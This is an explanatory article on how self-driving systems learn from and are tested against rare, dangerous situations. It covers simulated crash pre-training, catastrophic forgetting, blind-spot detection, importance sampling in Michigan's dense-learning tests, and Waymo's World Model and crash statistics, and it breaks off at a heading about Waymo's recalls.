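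Two features of the design limit what the network could learn. The team left out slippery roads because they found road friction hard to adjust in their game engine, although 12% of the red-light crashes in NHTSA's figures happened on slippery roads in bad weather. Both cars also followed preset routes, and neither reacted to the other. The network was trained to predict the steering angle, so images of an approaching collision were paired with the steering of a car that did nothing to avoid it. From these examples, the network could learn what a car on a collision course looks like, but not how to steer away from it.

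### What the accuracy gain measures

After this first stage, the team trained the same network on real driving data and compared it with one that had started from random weights. The pre-trained network was 5 percentage points more accurate after 10 passes through the data and 9 points more accurate after 30. An improved version of the network gained 9.8 points. On 166 real dashboard images, the average difference from the human driver's steering angle fell from 3.32 to 2.28 degrees.

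These gains are in ordinary driving. Simulated roads can teach a network to find the edges of a lane whether or not the simulation includes accidents. A fairer comparison would have included a second network, pre-trained on the same amount of simulated driving without accidents. Without that second network, nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the accidents.

The collision tests are more relevant, but they took place in another simulator, DeepDrive. In one example, the baseline car hit the car in front while changing lanes, whereas the pre-trained car passed it. In the other, the pre-trained car turned right to avoid a vehicle that was wrongly crossing an intersection. Akhauri and colleagues give no collision rates for these tests, so the examples only illustrate what the network could do. The team had no annotated recordings of real crashes to test it on. They had considered dashcam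 videos from the internet, but the images were often too blurred and had no steering angles.

### How later training can erase accident knowledge

Even if the first stage teaches a network to avoid accidents, the second stage may undo this. For example, suppose a network has a detector that outputs 1 for a car cutting across the road and 0.2 for a car waiting in a side street. The network multiplies this output by a weight w to get the number of degrees to steer away. Training on simulated accidents has set w to 10. The second stage's real data contains many waiting cars, for which the correct steering angle is 0 degrees, and no crossing cars.

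For each waiting car, the squared error is (0.2w)², and its slope with respect to w is 0.08w. With a learning rate of 0.1, each example shrinks w by 0.8%. After 300 waiting cars, w has fallen from 10 to about 0.9, and the network barely steers away from a crossing car. If the detector had output exactly 0 for waiting cars instead of 0.2, the slope would have been zero and w would not have changed. A network retains what it learned about accidents in weights that ordinary driving does not use, but it uses most of its weights for both.

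Fine-tuning can make a model lose abilities it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this in nine models that had learned from general images and text before their makers fine-tuned them for driving. On 1,000 unusual road scenes, the models retained between 30% and 74% of their original ability to pick out the important objects. When the team fine-tuned one base model themselves, its score on traffic questions rose from 28.7 to 35.4, but its score for noticing important objects fell from 36.8 to 23.6. The study tested descriptions of images but did not test steering.

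*World Engine* (2026) has more direct evidence from driving. It took a network trained on real recordings and trained it further on various kinds of data. It then tested the results on 288 rare, dangerous scenes, rebuilt from separate recordings as interactive simulations. A run succeeded if the car went four seconds without hitting anything or leaving the road.

| Further training on | Score in ordinary scenes | Success in rare scenes |
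|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6 | 73.7% |
| Ordinary recordings | 87.7 | 69.6% |
| Recordings of rare scenes | 88.5 | 73.4% |
| Fixed synthetic versions of rare scenes | 82.6 | 87.2% |
| Interactive rare scenes with varied traffic | 89.0 | 88.9% |

Training on more ordinary driving improved the network's performance in ordinary driving but made it slightly worse in dangerous scenes. The decline was about 12 scenes out of 288, which is modest evidence. The fixed synthetic scenes had the opposite effect, but they also made the car progress much more slowly along its route, and a car can avoid many collisions by hanging back.

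One remedy is to penalise changes to the weights that the earlier task relied on. Elastic weight consolidation adds the penalty

(k/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ\*)²

to the training loss, where θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ\* is its value after the first stage, Fᵢ measures how much the first task depended on it, and k sets the strength. In the example above, a penalty of 0.16(w − 10)² would stop w from falling below 8. The car would still steer 8 degrees away from a crossing car, but it would also steer 1.6 degrees away from every waiting one. *Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that this kind of penalty reduced forgetting in a driving planner. Its own method cut forgetting by 41% compared with retraining the whole planner by reinforcement learning.

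*World Engine* used two other safeguards. It penalised the policy when its choice of actions differed greatly from the original policy's, and it mixed ordinary recordings with the dangerous scenes. Mixing would also suit Akhauri and colleagues' method, whose second stage could have kept some simulated accidents in the data.

Training for too long can also make a driving model worse. In *MindDrive* (2025), extra rounds of reinforcement learning in a simulator reduced a model's success rate from 55% to 45%, a drop the paper attributes to forgetting.

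### Synthetic crashes that include the right response

*CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) supplies the evasive steering that was missing in 2020. The method rebuilds a real street recording as an editable 3D scene, sends one of the recorded cars onto a collision course, and computes a swerve or a braking manoeuvre that would avoid the crash. The network learns to copy this manoeuvre. The method produced 188 usable scenes from 53 recordings, and each scene took about 20 minutes to compute.

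They fine-tuned two existing driving networks on 100 of these scenes mixed with 100 ordinary ones. They tested each network on 2,000 collision courses in a separate simulated benchmark built with different rendering software. One network, SparseDrive, collided in 52.7% of runs before fine-tuning and 28.2% after. The other, UniAD, improved only from 66.7% to 65.2%.

Training reduced the average gap between UniAD's planned path and the computed escape route from 16.8 to 2.0 metres, measured three seconds ahead on 20 scenes kept out of the training data. But a plan that looks right on a recording may fail when the car has to keep replanning as the scene changes. The team suggest that SparseDrive did better because it chooses from a list of candidate manoeuvres, to which they had added nine evasive ones, but they did not test this explanation. Lengthening the list alone increased collisions,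 to 57.0% of runs.

SparseDrive's gain came with plans that strayed further from the human driver's path in ordinary recorded driving, by 1.62 metres at three seconds compared with 0.95. Its collision results were best after two passes through the data and then worsened. The team kept the version from the second pass, and if they chose it on the same benchmark, the reported gain is slightly overstated.

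None of these tests involved a real accident, but *World Engine* also applied its method to Huawei's production driving system. In simulated tests of cars cutting in, collisions fell by 45.5%. The team then drove about 200 kilometres in Shanghai, where the retrained system needed no interventions and the original needed one. By the rule of three, no interventions in 200 kilometres is compatible with a rate of one every 67 kilometres, so the drive was too short to show that the retrained system needs fewer interventions.

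*Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (2025) tested a driving network on held-out real recordings. A small amount of targeted synthetic video improved the network's predicted paths without harming its overall driving. The improvements were in sharp left turns and around pedestrians and cyclists, which are difficult situations but not crashes.

The best evidence on real crashes comes from a model trained on videos of real accidents. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) is about networks that generate video of what will happen next if the car follows a given path. Nearly all the recordings used to train these networks end safely. The team trained one on 6,194 dashcam clips of crashes along with ordinary driving. Path labels were missing, so the team estimated each car's path from the video.

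In a test on 100 real accidents outside its training data, starting half a second before impact, the new model predicted a collision in 86 cases, compared with 9 and 12 for two existing models. The existing models often had the car slow down or stop, contrary to the path they had been given, or kept the other vehicle at a constant distance. The new model also predicted a collision in 8% of uneventful clips from the same collection, compared with 2% for each of the others.

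The researchers also drove a van towards a pedestrian dummy in six trials and later had the model choose between braking and continuing at selected moments. It chose braking at all 30 moments when the dummy was crossing, while one of the older models did so at 9 of them. A person drove throughout, so the trials did not test the model's control of the van.

### Blind spots

*World Engine* can rebuild only the kinds of danger its recordings contain. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2020), in *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer*, consider a harder case, in which the policy cannot perceive the feature that makes a situation dangerous. In their example, a car trained in a simulator without emergency vehicles perceives an ambulance on a real road as a big white car and drives on when it should pull over.

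They define a blind spot as an observation for which the learned action is unacceptable in at least one of the real situations that produce it. In the example, suppose 5% of the large white vehicles that come up behind the car are ambulances. The penalty is 100 points for blocking an ambulance and 1 point for pulling over needlessly.

| Response to a large white vehicle | Average cost in the simulator | Average cost on the road |
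|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 0 | 5 |
| Pull over | 1 | 0.95 |
| Pull over only for ambulances | impossible | 0, but impossible without a way to tell them apart |

Training in the simulator selects the first response. Adding another million simulated vans, or varying their size and colour, would not change that, because none of them needs the road cleared. Training on real data would favour the second response, which is needlessly cautious 95% of the time. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore leave the policy unchanged and train a separate model to predict where it is likely to be wrong, so that the system can ask a person for help there.

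The model learns from two kinds of feedback. With corrections, a person watches the policy act and flags unacceptable actions. With demonstrations, the person does the task, and the system records where it would have acted differently. Demonstrations are easier to collect but harder to interpret, because both actions may be acceptable.

Approval is also weak evidence because, by the rule of three, even 50 approvals in a row would not rule out that 5% of white vehicles are ambulances. The team use a statistical procedure to estimate the noise in the labels and the true blind spots together. A classifier then extends the result to unlabelled observations. This works only if blind spots correlate with something the policy can perceive, such as a vehicle's size or colour.

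They tested the method in two modified video games, with a program in place of the person. In one, the policy had learned to catch falling fruit and then encountered bad fruit that it could not distinguish from good. The table shows how well the model identified blind spots in unlabelled states when the overseer objected only to serious errors. The F1 score combines missed blind spots and false alarms, and a score of 1 is perfect.

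| Source of the labels | F1 score |
|---|---|
| States chosen at random, comparing actions | 0.83 |
| Corrections | 0.52 |
| Demonstrations, comparing actions | 0.27 |

Demonstrations worked badly because a good player avoids bad fruit, so they rarely included the states in which the policy would have gone wrong. Random states worked best, but using them on a road would mean placing the car in random dangers. In both games, a policy that requested help at predicted blind spots still scored higher than one that never did, and its requests were fairly infrequent.

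### A teacher that takes over

Having a person watch every action is expensive. In *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) use a second policy, the teacher, instead. The teacher first learns basic driving on a simpler simulated highway. A student policy then learns to change lanes in the target task, and the teacher takes over when the student gets too close to another car.

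The safety cost at each step is

c = max(0, 1 − gap/(1.2 × speed)),

with the gap in metres and the speed in metres per second. At 20 metres per second, a gap of 24 metres or more costs nothing and a gap of 12 metres costs 0.5. If the cost exceeds a threshold, the teacher drives for the rest of the episode. The threshold rises when the teacher has recently been driving less than a target share of the time, which gives a safer student more freedom. Training also penalises the student for actions the teacher would seldom take, and the penalty grows when the student breaks its safety limit.

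All the results come from simulation. In the last column, the simulator replayed the recorded movements of real cars on a Californian motorway:

| Method | Crash rate in simulated traffic, light to heavy | Crash rate in replayed traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 1–2% | 9% |
| Fine-tuning the teacher | 2–5% | 10% |
| An earlier teacher-guided method | 1–4% | 11% |
| PPO with a safety limit, no transfer | 5–6% | 15% |
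| SAC with a safety limit, no transfer | 6–9% | 39% |

PPO and SAC are standard reinforcement learning algorithms. In simulated traffic, the new method crashed less than half as often as PPO and was faster. Its advantage over plain fine-tuning nearly disappeared in replayed traffic. Reliably distinguishing a 9% crash rate from a 10% crash rate there would take more than 6,000 test drives per method. Replayed cars cannot brake for the car the network is driving, which may explain some of the extra crashes.

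The teacher intervenes only after a gap has closed, and the cost does not include the sideways distance between cars. Huang and colleagues prove that the combined policy's reward stays within a certain amount of the teacher's, but do not claim that the policy guarantees safety. The teacher also learned in a simulator, so it can be unprepared for the same situations as the student. For example, if neither had encountered an ambulance, the teacher would have no reason to pull over for one.

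## Training on the dangerous moments of simulated traffic

Most of the driving methods described so far began with dangerous scenes that somebody had listed, staged or recorded. A traffic simulator can also produce crashes that nobody designed, if its simulated drivers behave as people do, mistakes included. But these crashes will be about as rare as they are on real roads. Henry Liu and Shuo Feng, who worked together at the University of Michigan, developed ways to find the few dangerous moments in simulated traffic and learn from those alone.

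### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng use the phrase "curse of rarity" for a problem worse than a shortage of examples. Driving has too many variables, such as weather, road layout and the behaviour of everyone nearby, for a developer to list all the dangerous combinations. A network therefore has to learn them from samples, and noise from the ordinary samples overwhelms the information in the rare ones. According to Liu and Feng, the usual remedies for unbalanced training data work when ordinary examples outnumber rare ones by up to about 1,000 to one. In driving, the ratio often exceeds a million to one.

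The problem shows up in the basic formula of many reinforcement learning methods. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s. Training estimates how to change the network's weights from n sampled moments:

g = (1/n) Σ Q̂(sᵢ, aᵢ) ∇ log π(aᵢ|sᵢ).

Q̂ estimates the reward that will follow the chosen action, and ∇ log π is the change in the weights that would make that action more likely. The formula, known as the policy gradient, makes actions more likely if high rewards tend to follow them.

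At most moments in a drive, no available action changes the chance of a crash. The terms for those moments average to zero, because making one action more likely makes the others less likely and the effects cancel. But the individual terms are seldom zero. Early in training, Q̂ is little better than a random number, so each uneventful moment pushes the weights in an arbitrary direction.

Suppose a fraction p of moments are critical, meaning that the choice of action does matter. Consider a single weight, let m be the average term in critical moments, and let σ² be the average squared term in both kinds of moment. When p is small, the average of g is pm and its variance is about σ²/n. The relative variance, which is the variance divided by the square of the average, is then

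σ²/(n m² p²).

As p falls, the noise stays about the same while the signal shrinks. If the developer instead counts every ordinary term as zero, the average of g does not change, but its variance falls to about pσ²/n. The relative variance becomes

σ²/(n m² p).

When p is one in a million and m equals σ, an estimate with a typical error of 10% takes 100 trillion samples if training uses every moment, and 100 million if it uses only the critical ones. If a safer policy meets a tenth as many critical moments, training on every moment needs a hundred times as many samples.

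Liu and Feng prove that discarding the ordinary moments cuts the variance by a factor of at least 1/p. Like the calculation above, their proof assumes that the two kinds of moment give terms of similar size, which is most plausible at the start of training. They describe the variance as growing exponentially with rarity, but they define rarity as −log₁₀ p, roughly the number of zeros in "one in 1,000,000", so the exponential growth amounts to a factor of 1/p.

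Discarding the ordinary moments removes noise but doesn't create more critical ones. The 100 million samples in the example still contain only about 100 critical moments, and the simulator still has to generate all the ordinary ones.

### Sampling danger on purpose

Importance sampling addresses that shortage. The tester makes dangerous behaviour more common in the simulator and then multiplies each outcome by a weight that corrects for the exaggeration. If a drive x has probability P(x) in natural traffic and q(x) in the altered traffic, the estimated crash rate is

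(1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where I is 1 if the drive ends in a crash and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a neighbouring driver cuts in sharply in one encounter out of 10,000, and the car under test crashes in a tenth of those encounters and in no others. Its true crash rate is one in 100,000 encounters. If the tester makes that driver cut in sharply half the time, each crash gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 2,000 encounters the car would crash about 100 times, and the estimated crash rate would be 100 × 0.0002/2,000, which is again one in 100,000.

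| | Natural traffic | Altered traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a sharp cut-in | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2 |
| Chance of a crash | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20 |
| Weight of each crash | 1 | 0.0002 |
| Encounters needed for a 10% standard error | 10 million | 1,900 |

Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019), in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, describe an ideal sampler that would generate only crashes, in their natural proportions. Every sample's weight would then equal the crash rate, so a single sample would give the exact rate. Building this sampler requires knowing the crash rate in advance, but a close approximation is still very useful. Their sampler for cut-ins, based on eight driving styles, was about 10,000 times faster than plain simulation.

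A bad sampler can give a less precise estimate than plain simulation. Suppose the car also crashes in a tenth of the encounters in which the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly, which also happens once in 10,000 encounters. The true crash rate is now two in 100,000. Suppose the sampler still makes half of all encounters sharp cut-ins but makes sudden braking a hundred times rarer than it really is. A million simulated encounters then have a 90% chance of including no braking crash. In that case the estimate is about one in 100,000, half the true rate, and its apparent error is very small. If a braking crash does occur, its weight of 100 raises the estimate to more than five times the true rate. This sampler needs 50 times as many encounters as plain simulation to reach the same precision.

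The tester can avoid this by leaving the other half of the encounters natural. Sudden braking then keeps half its usual frequency, so each crash it causes has a weight of only 2. If the sampler never produces sudden braking, running more encounters cannot correct the estimate.

Long drives are also difficult because a drive's weight is the product of the ratios for every decision the sampler has altered. If 100 independent decisions each have a ratio with an average of 1 and a variance of 0.1, the average squared weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000. According to Liu and Feng, this growth is why earlier importance-sampling tests mostly covered short scenes with few vehicles.

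### Teaching other cars when to be dangerous

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to do the sampling. Every tenth of a second, a scoring rule searches for the vehicle most likely to cause a crash and the manoeuvre that would cause it. The network sets only the probability of that manoeuvre. All other vehicles behave naturally, so they leave the importance weight unchanged. This keeps the weights manageable even on long drives.

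*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a later description of the scoring rule. The score is the probability that a person would make the manoeuvre, multiplied by the estimated probability that it would end in a crash. The testers do not look inside the car's software, so they estimate the crash probability from a model of human driving. The rule may therefore miss situations that people handle easily but the car does not. Natural traffic can still expose such failures, though more slowly.

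Ordinary reinforcement learning could not train the network, for the reasons given above, so Feng and colleagues kept only the moments when the score indicated some risk of a crash within about a second. They also connected each critical moment directly to the next, because a learner usually passes information about a crash back through every step that led to it, and each step adds noise. In one simulated crash, a car cut in and made the test car brake, and 2.8 seconds later another car changed lanes and hit it. Dense learning skips the 28 steps in between, which contained nothing useful.

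To test how much dense learning helped, the team trained networks to control the eight nearest vehicles and cause as many crashes as possible. A crash earned 20 points and anything else earned nothing. Dense learning discarded 80.5% of the drives entirely and 99.3% of all steps. Networks trained on the remaining data learned to cause crashes, while those trained with the same algorithm on all the data never improved.

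For testing, the team rewarded the network for reducing the variance of the crash estimate. Each crash lowered the reward in proportion to the crash's weight, so the reward was highest when the most probable crashes were common in the test. A network that simply caused crashes would be a poor sampler, because it would produce spectacular crashes more often than likely ones.

If the network under training also generates the data, it can avoid this reward's penalty for a kind of crash by no longer producing that kind. The variance then seems to fall while the estimate misses real crashes, as in the braking example. Feng and colleagues tried this arrangement, and the resulting sampler underestimated the crash rate. They solved this by collecting all the training data with a fixed sampler that made the dangerous manoeuvre with a probability of 1% and otherwise followed natural behaviour.

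### Simulated roads and two test tracks

The researchers measured how many test drives it took to estimate a crash rate to within 30%. In the first two rows, the traffic followed recordings of real drivers:

| Road | Natural traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane motorway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane motorway, 25 kilometres | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
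| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Motorway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

On the short motorway, the car crashed once in about 6 million drives in natural traffic and once in about 310 in trained traffic. Crashes became 20,000 times more common, but testing became only 2,100 times faster. Because the weights were uneven, reaching the required precision took about 290 crashes in trained traffic, compared with about 30 in natural traffic. After weighting, the crash types and impact speeds matched those in natural traffic.

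The track tests used a real Lincoln car running Autoware, an open-source driving system. The car drove on an empty track in Michigan while the simulator surrounded it with virtual traffic. Radio units beside the track sent the car the positions of the virtual vehicles and sent its own position to the simulator, with an average delay of 33 milliseconds. The virtual cars could react to the real one, and collisions with them caused no damage. Because the car received the positions directly, the tests covered its decisions and physical movement but not its ability to recognise traffic with cameras.

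The enormous speed-up on the tracks was measured with a simpler model of how people drive. The team used it because they expected the full traffic model to require about 10,000 laps, too many for a university group. The factor of roughly 1,000 to 2,000 from the simulations is a better guide to what the method can do in realistic traffic.

### The weights depend on a model of human drivers

The main objection to the method is that P, the natural probability in the numerator of every weight, comes from a traffic model, so an error in the model causes an error in the estimated crash rate. In the cut-in example, if the model assumes one sharp cut-in per 10,000 encounters but people actually make three, the estimated crash rate is a third of the true one. As with the simulated skids earlier, running more tests would not correct the error.

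Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that they agree, on average, with the results of the team's own natural-traffic simulator. They fitted that simulator to two large Michigan collections of everyday driving and argued that it therefore represents safety on real roads. But everyday driving contains very few crashes, and Liu and Feng point out that for behaviour with a probability of about one in a million, even a small absolute error in the model can be fatal.

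Liu and colleagues accept that a simulator fitted to driving records can get the frequency of crashes wrong. Their answer is to build human error into it. At each time step, every simulated driver has some probability of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while, which can lead to dangerous cut-ins, missed red lights and bad left turns. The team then adjust the probabilities to match crash statistics. If error i contributes Aₖᵢ to the frequency of crash type k, and Rₖ is the real frequency of that type, they choose multipliers Iᵢ that minimise

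Σₖ |Σᵢ Aₖᵢ Iᵢ − Rₖ|.

They keep each multiplier between 0.5 and 2, run the simulator again and repeat until the mix of crashes settles.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), by the same team, reports that the simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records for 2016 to 2021. The crash types were also similar to those recorded in Ann Arbor. The team present this agreement as validation, but most of it probably comes from tuning the simulator to crash statistics. A more demanding check would be to tune the simulator on one city and predict the crashes in another.

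A traffic model can match human crash rates exactly and still give the wrong crash rate for a self-driving car. Suppose that in one model people cut in sharply once in 10,000 encounters and the other driver fails to avoid a crash 1% of the time. In a second model they cut in twice as often, but the other driver fails half as often. Both models give one human crash per million encounters, but a self-driving car that crashes in 10% of sharp cut-ins would appear twice as dangerous in the second. We cannot tell from crash records which model is right, because they include only the cases in which the other driver failed.

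Recordings of ordinary traffic can help with this when the dangerous behaviour is fairly common. For a separate scripted test, Liu and colleagues extracted 11,701 cut-ins from one public dataset, enough to estimate how close and how fast people usually cut in. Running a red light at speed is much rarer in such data. *RCG* (2025) instead fine-tunes a model of driving behaviour on recordings of real crashes and uses it to score simulated attacks by how closely they resemble real accidents. This can make the attacks more plausible, but resemblance alone does not show how often each kind of accident happens.

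These errors matter less when the car is much more dangerous than a human driver. Liu and colleagues tested a newer version of Autoware in about 3,500 simulated laps of the urban track and estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. Even if the traffic model were wrong by a factor of ten, Autoware would still be far more dangerous than a person. Autoware also did badly in the scripted test, which used no weights. It passed only 6 of 14 basic driving skills and hit a pedestrian in 79% of the cases where one crossed away from a crosswalk. For a car about as safe as a human driver, an error of a factor of two in the traffic model could change which of the two appears safer.

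The tests also found faults that nobody had thought to look for. One fault made the car stop permanently in a small roundabout when another vehicle edged in at a particular relative position. Autoware's developers fixed it after the team reported it. As on the earlier track, the software received the exact position of every object. Liu and colleagues say the main gaps remaining between their simulator and the road are realistic sensor data and realistic human behaviour over long periods.

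### Training the car itself

The same idea can improve the car as well as test it, but the useful moments are different. A moment is critical for testing if the surrounding traffic, which the network controls, can change the outcome, whereas for improving the car, the network controls the car and the car's own action has to make the difference. The network therefore learns as little from a crash that no steering or braking could have prevented as it does from an empty road.

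Near misses show which actions matter, and they are far more numerous than crashes. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) argues that learning from crashes alone is statistically inefficient, and that using high-risk near misses reduces the variance of crash estimates. Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026) describes new work from the same group. In it, Liu reports that simulated tests produce about a thousand near misses for every crash. He also describes a "seesaw problem", in which training a car to fix one failure later brings out another. The team found that training on crashes and near misses together worked better than concentrating on crashes.

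Michigan Engineering reports a 90% improvement in safety performance at the university's test track, but gives no crash rates from before or after. If the figure means a tenfold drop in crashes, a car that started at Autoware's simulated rate would still crash about 100 times as often as a person. The figure probably comes from the study whose code the group posted in 2024 under the title *Breaking through safety performance stagnation in autonomous vehicles with dense learning*.

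*From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) does report crash rates, for a related method that also trains a driving policy against simulated attackers but does not use dense learning:

| Traffic used in training | Crash rate in simulated tests |
|---|---|
| Replayed traffic | 18.7% |
| Attackers | 16.0% |
| Attackers that leave a way to escape | 14.8% |
| The full method, which also selects scenes by how much the policy can learn from them | 11.8% |

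The policy trained with the full method crashed about a third less often than the one trained on replayed traffic. It also reached a crash rate below 16% with about 40% fewer training steps than a policy trained against plain attackers. The figures have margins of 1 to 3 percentage points, so the small gain from requiring an escape route could be due to chance. The gain from choosing scenes well is clearer, since two other ways of choosing them left the crash rate at nearly 15%.

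Training on exaggerated danger can also make a car too cautious. Suppose the car loses 1 point each time it slows down for a neighbouring vehicle that drifts towards the lane marking. If it drives on and the neighbour cuts in sharply, it has a 10% chance of a crash, which carries a penalty of 1,000 points. In natural traffic, one in 10,000 drifting neighbours cuts in sharply, so driving on loses an average of 0.01 points and is the better choice. In training traffic where half of them do, driving on loses an average of 50 points, so the car learns to slow down for every drifting neighbour. Applying the importance weights during training brings the average loss back to 0.01 points, but the car's behaviour then depends on the traffic model, as its test score already does.

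## Waymo's generated rare events and its 2026 recalls

In the Michigan tests, the simulator gave the driving software the exact position of every virtual car, so the tests could not reveal a failure to detect one. Testing the whole system requires a simulator that also produces what the sensors would record. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, announced one, called World Model, in February 2026. The company showed it generating camera images and lidar readings of events its cars have rarely or never encountered, including a tornado, an elephant and a flooded street.

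Two months later, a Waymo car drove onto a flooded road in Texas. Waymo issued four recalls between May and November, and California barred its cars from freeways. During those months, the company also published its best crash figures yet.

### A general video model adapted to driving

Genie 3, from Alphabet's Google DeepMind, is a general-purpose world model, meaning a network that predicts what will happen next given someone's actions. It learned from a very large and varied collection of videos and generates scenes that a user can move through. Waymo trained it further for driving, so the source domain is general video and the target domain is the view from a Waymo car.

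Transfer learning supplies a lot of knowledge about how the world looks and moves, such as how snow settles on a road, how smoke hides what is behind it, or how a large animal walks. Most of this knowledge does not depend on who filmed the video. Waymo's main cities get almost no snow, so its own recordings contain little of it, but other people have filmed a great deal.

The cars also rely on lidar, which measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses and produces a cloud of points. Waymo trained the model further to generate a point cloud that matches the images. The two have to agree because the driving software combines them. If a lorry appeared in the images but not in the point cloud, the scene would test how the software copes with a broken sensor instead of a rare event.

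In rare events, the generated lidar is probably less reliable than the generated camera images. Ordinary videos contain no lidar data, so the model has to learn the link between images and lidar from scenes that Waymo's cars have recorded, then extend it to scenes they haven't. An elephant should cause little trouble, since it reflects a laser much as other solid objects do. Standing water is harder because it can reflect a pulse away from the sensor, leaving a hole in the point cloud or a false surface below the road. Videos of floods also seldom show how deep the water is, which determines whether a car can get through.

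Engineers control a scene in three ways:

- With driving inputs, they can rerun a recorded drive and have the car do something else.
- With the layout, they can move other road users, redraw the road or change the traffic lights.
- With a written prompt, they can change the weather or the time of day, or request an entirely invented scene.

Waymo can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded in the same place. Waymo considers this the most realistic option because it starts from a real event. Older methods rebuild a recorded scene from its images and break down when the simulated car strays far from the recorded route, because no camera recorded the street from there. The World Model fills in the missing view with a guess.

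### Why the surroundings have to react

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says replay is not enough because other road users repeat their recorded movements regardless of what the car does. In closed-loop simulation, they respond to the car.

Suppose a recording shows two cars travelling at 20 metres per second, one 20 metres behind the other. In the simulator, a new policy controls the front car and brakes at 4 metres per second squared where the original driver kept going. The replayed car behind keeps its recorded speed and hits the front car after about 3.2 seconds, when the gap has closed by ½ × 4 × 3.2², or about 20 metres. A real driver would probably have braked too. A policy trained on many such replays would learn that braking causes crashes.

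Replay can also hide a danger. If the recorded neighbour happened to give way, a policy that never gives way will look safe.

How well reactive traffic solves this depends on how realistically the simulated people behave, and the Michigan group's traffic model had the same weakness. There are few recordings of how drivers respond to a flood or a tornado.

### Little published evidence of fidelity

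Waymo supported its announcement with videos, point clouds that the reader can rotate, and a visual comparison with an older reconstruction method, but it published no measurements. It could have reported how closely generated lidar matches real lidar of the same street, or how often its software makes the same decisions in a generated scene as in the real one. Both tests need only ordinary recordings that the model was not trained on, and Waymo may well have run them internally.

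Waymo also published nothing on the harder question of whether training on generated rare events reduces failures in real ones. The crash-trained video model described earlier came from a much smaller project, but it was tested on real accidents.

Baidu, which runs the Apollo Go robotaxis in China, unveiled a similar system called Apollo World in November 2026. Lucia (2026), in *Baidu Tests a New Way to Train Robotaxis*, describes a closed-loop simulation of complete trips, including camera and lidar data. Baidu presents it mainly as a way to test its driving models, and one of its chief architects called it "an examiner of autonomous-driving safety". Baidu hopes to reduce the road testing that each new version of its driving model needs, which averages more than 700,000 kilometres.

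By the rule of three, even 700,000 kilometres without a crash would be compatible with a rate of one crash every 233,000 kilometres. That is about twice the rate at which American vehicles are involved in police-reported crashes, according to national figures Waymo cites. Road tests of that length are a weak check on rare events, so Baidu has good reason to want simulated tests. But Lucia reports no comparison between test results from Apollo World and results on the road.

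### The record on city streets

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The comparison covers only surface streets because the company has too few freeway miles.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, has made an independent comparison. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) uses the reports that robotaxi companies must file after a crash, and includes only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. It takes the mileage from Waymo because nobody else has it. The study covers about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, also excluding freeways.

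| Source and type of crash | Waymo's crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo: serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Waymo: any airbag deployed | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Waymo: any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Teoh and colleagues: reportable to police | 64 | 203 | 68% | 60% to 75% |
| Teoh and colleagues: non-fatal injury | 14 | 74 | 81% | 68% to 89% |

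The counts in the first three rows follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. Their intervals are calculated with the exact Poisson method, assuming the human rate is known.

The any-injury figure assumes that people don't report 32% of injury crashes. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74%. About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample were empty when they crashed, so there were fewer people to injure. Neither the correction nor the empty cars come close to explaining the difference.

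Teoh and colleagues add that the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a car can beat it without being safe. IIHS president David Harkey said in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

### Too few miles to judge deaths

Waymo acknowledges that it has not yet driven far enough to compare its fatality rate with that of human drivers. Its mileage nearly equals the 272 million death-free miles needed to match the national rate for 2025, but that rate includes freeways and country roads. On streets like those Waymo uses, the human drivers in the IIHS data were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, a rate that would have put Waymo's cars in about six fatal crashes so far.

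Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries, and has three such crashes in total. Its rate of fatal crashes would be significantly below the human rate at the 95% level if one of the three was fatal, but not if two were. Because a single crash could change the result, these data are still weak evidence that Waymo has a lower rate of fatal crashes than human drivers.

Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but because the reconstructions are based on human drivers' crashes, they cannot include a fatal crash that only a machine would cause.

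### Four recalls in seven months

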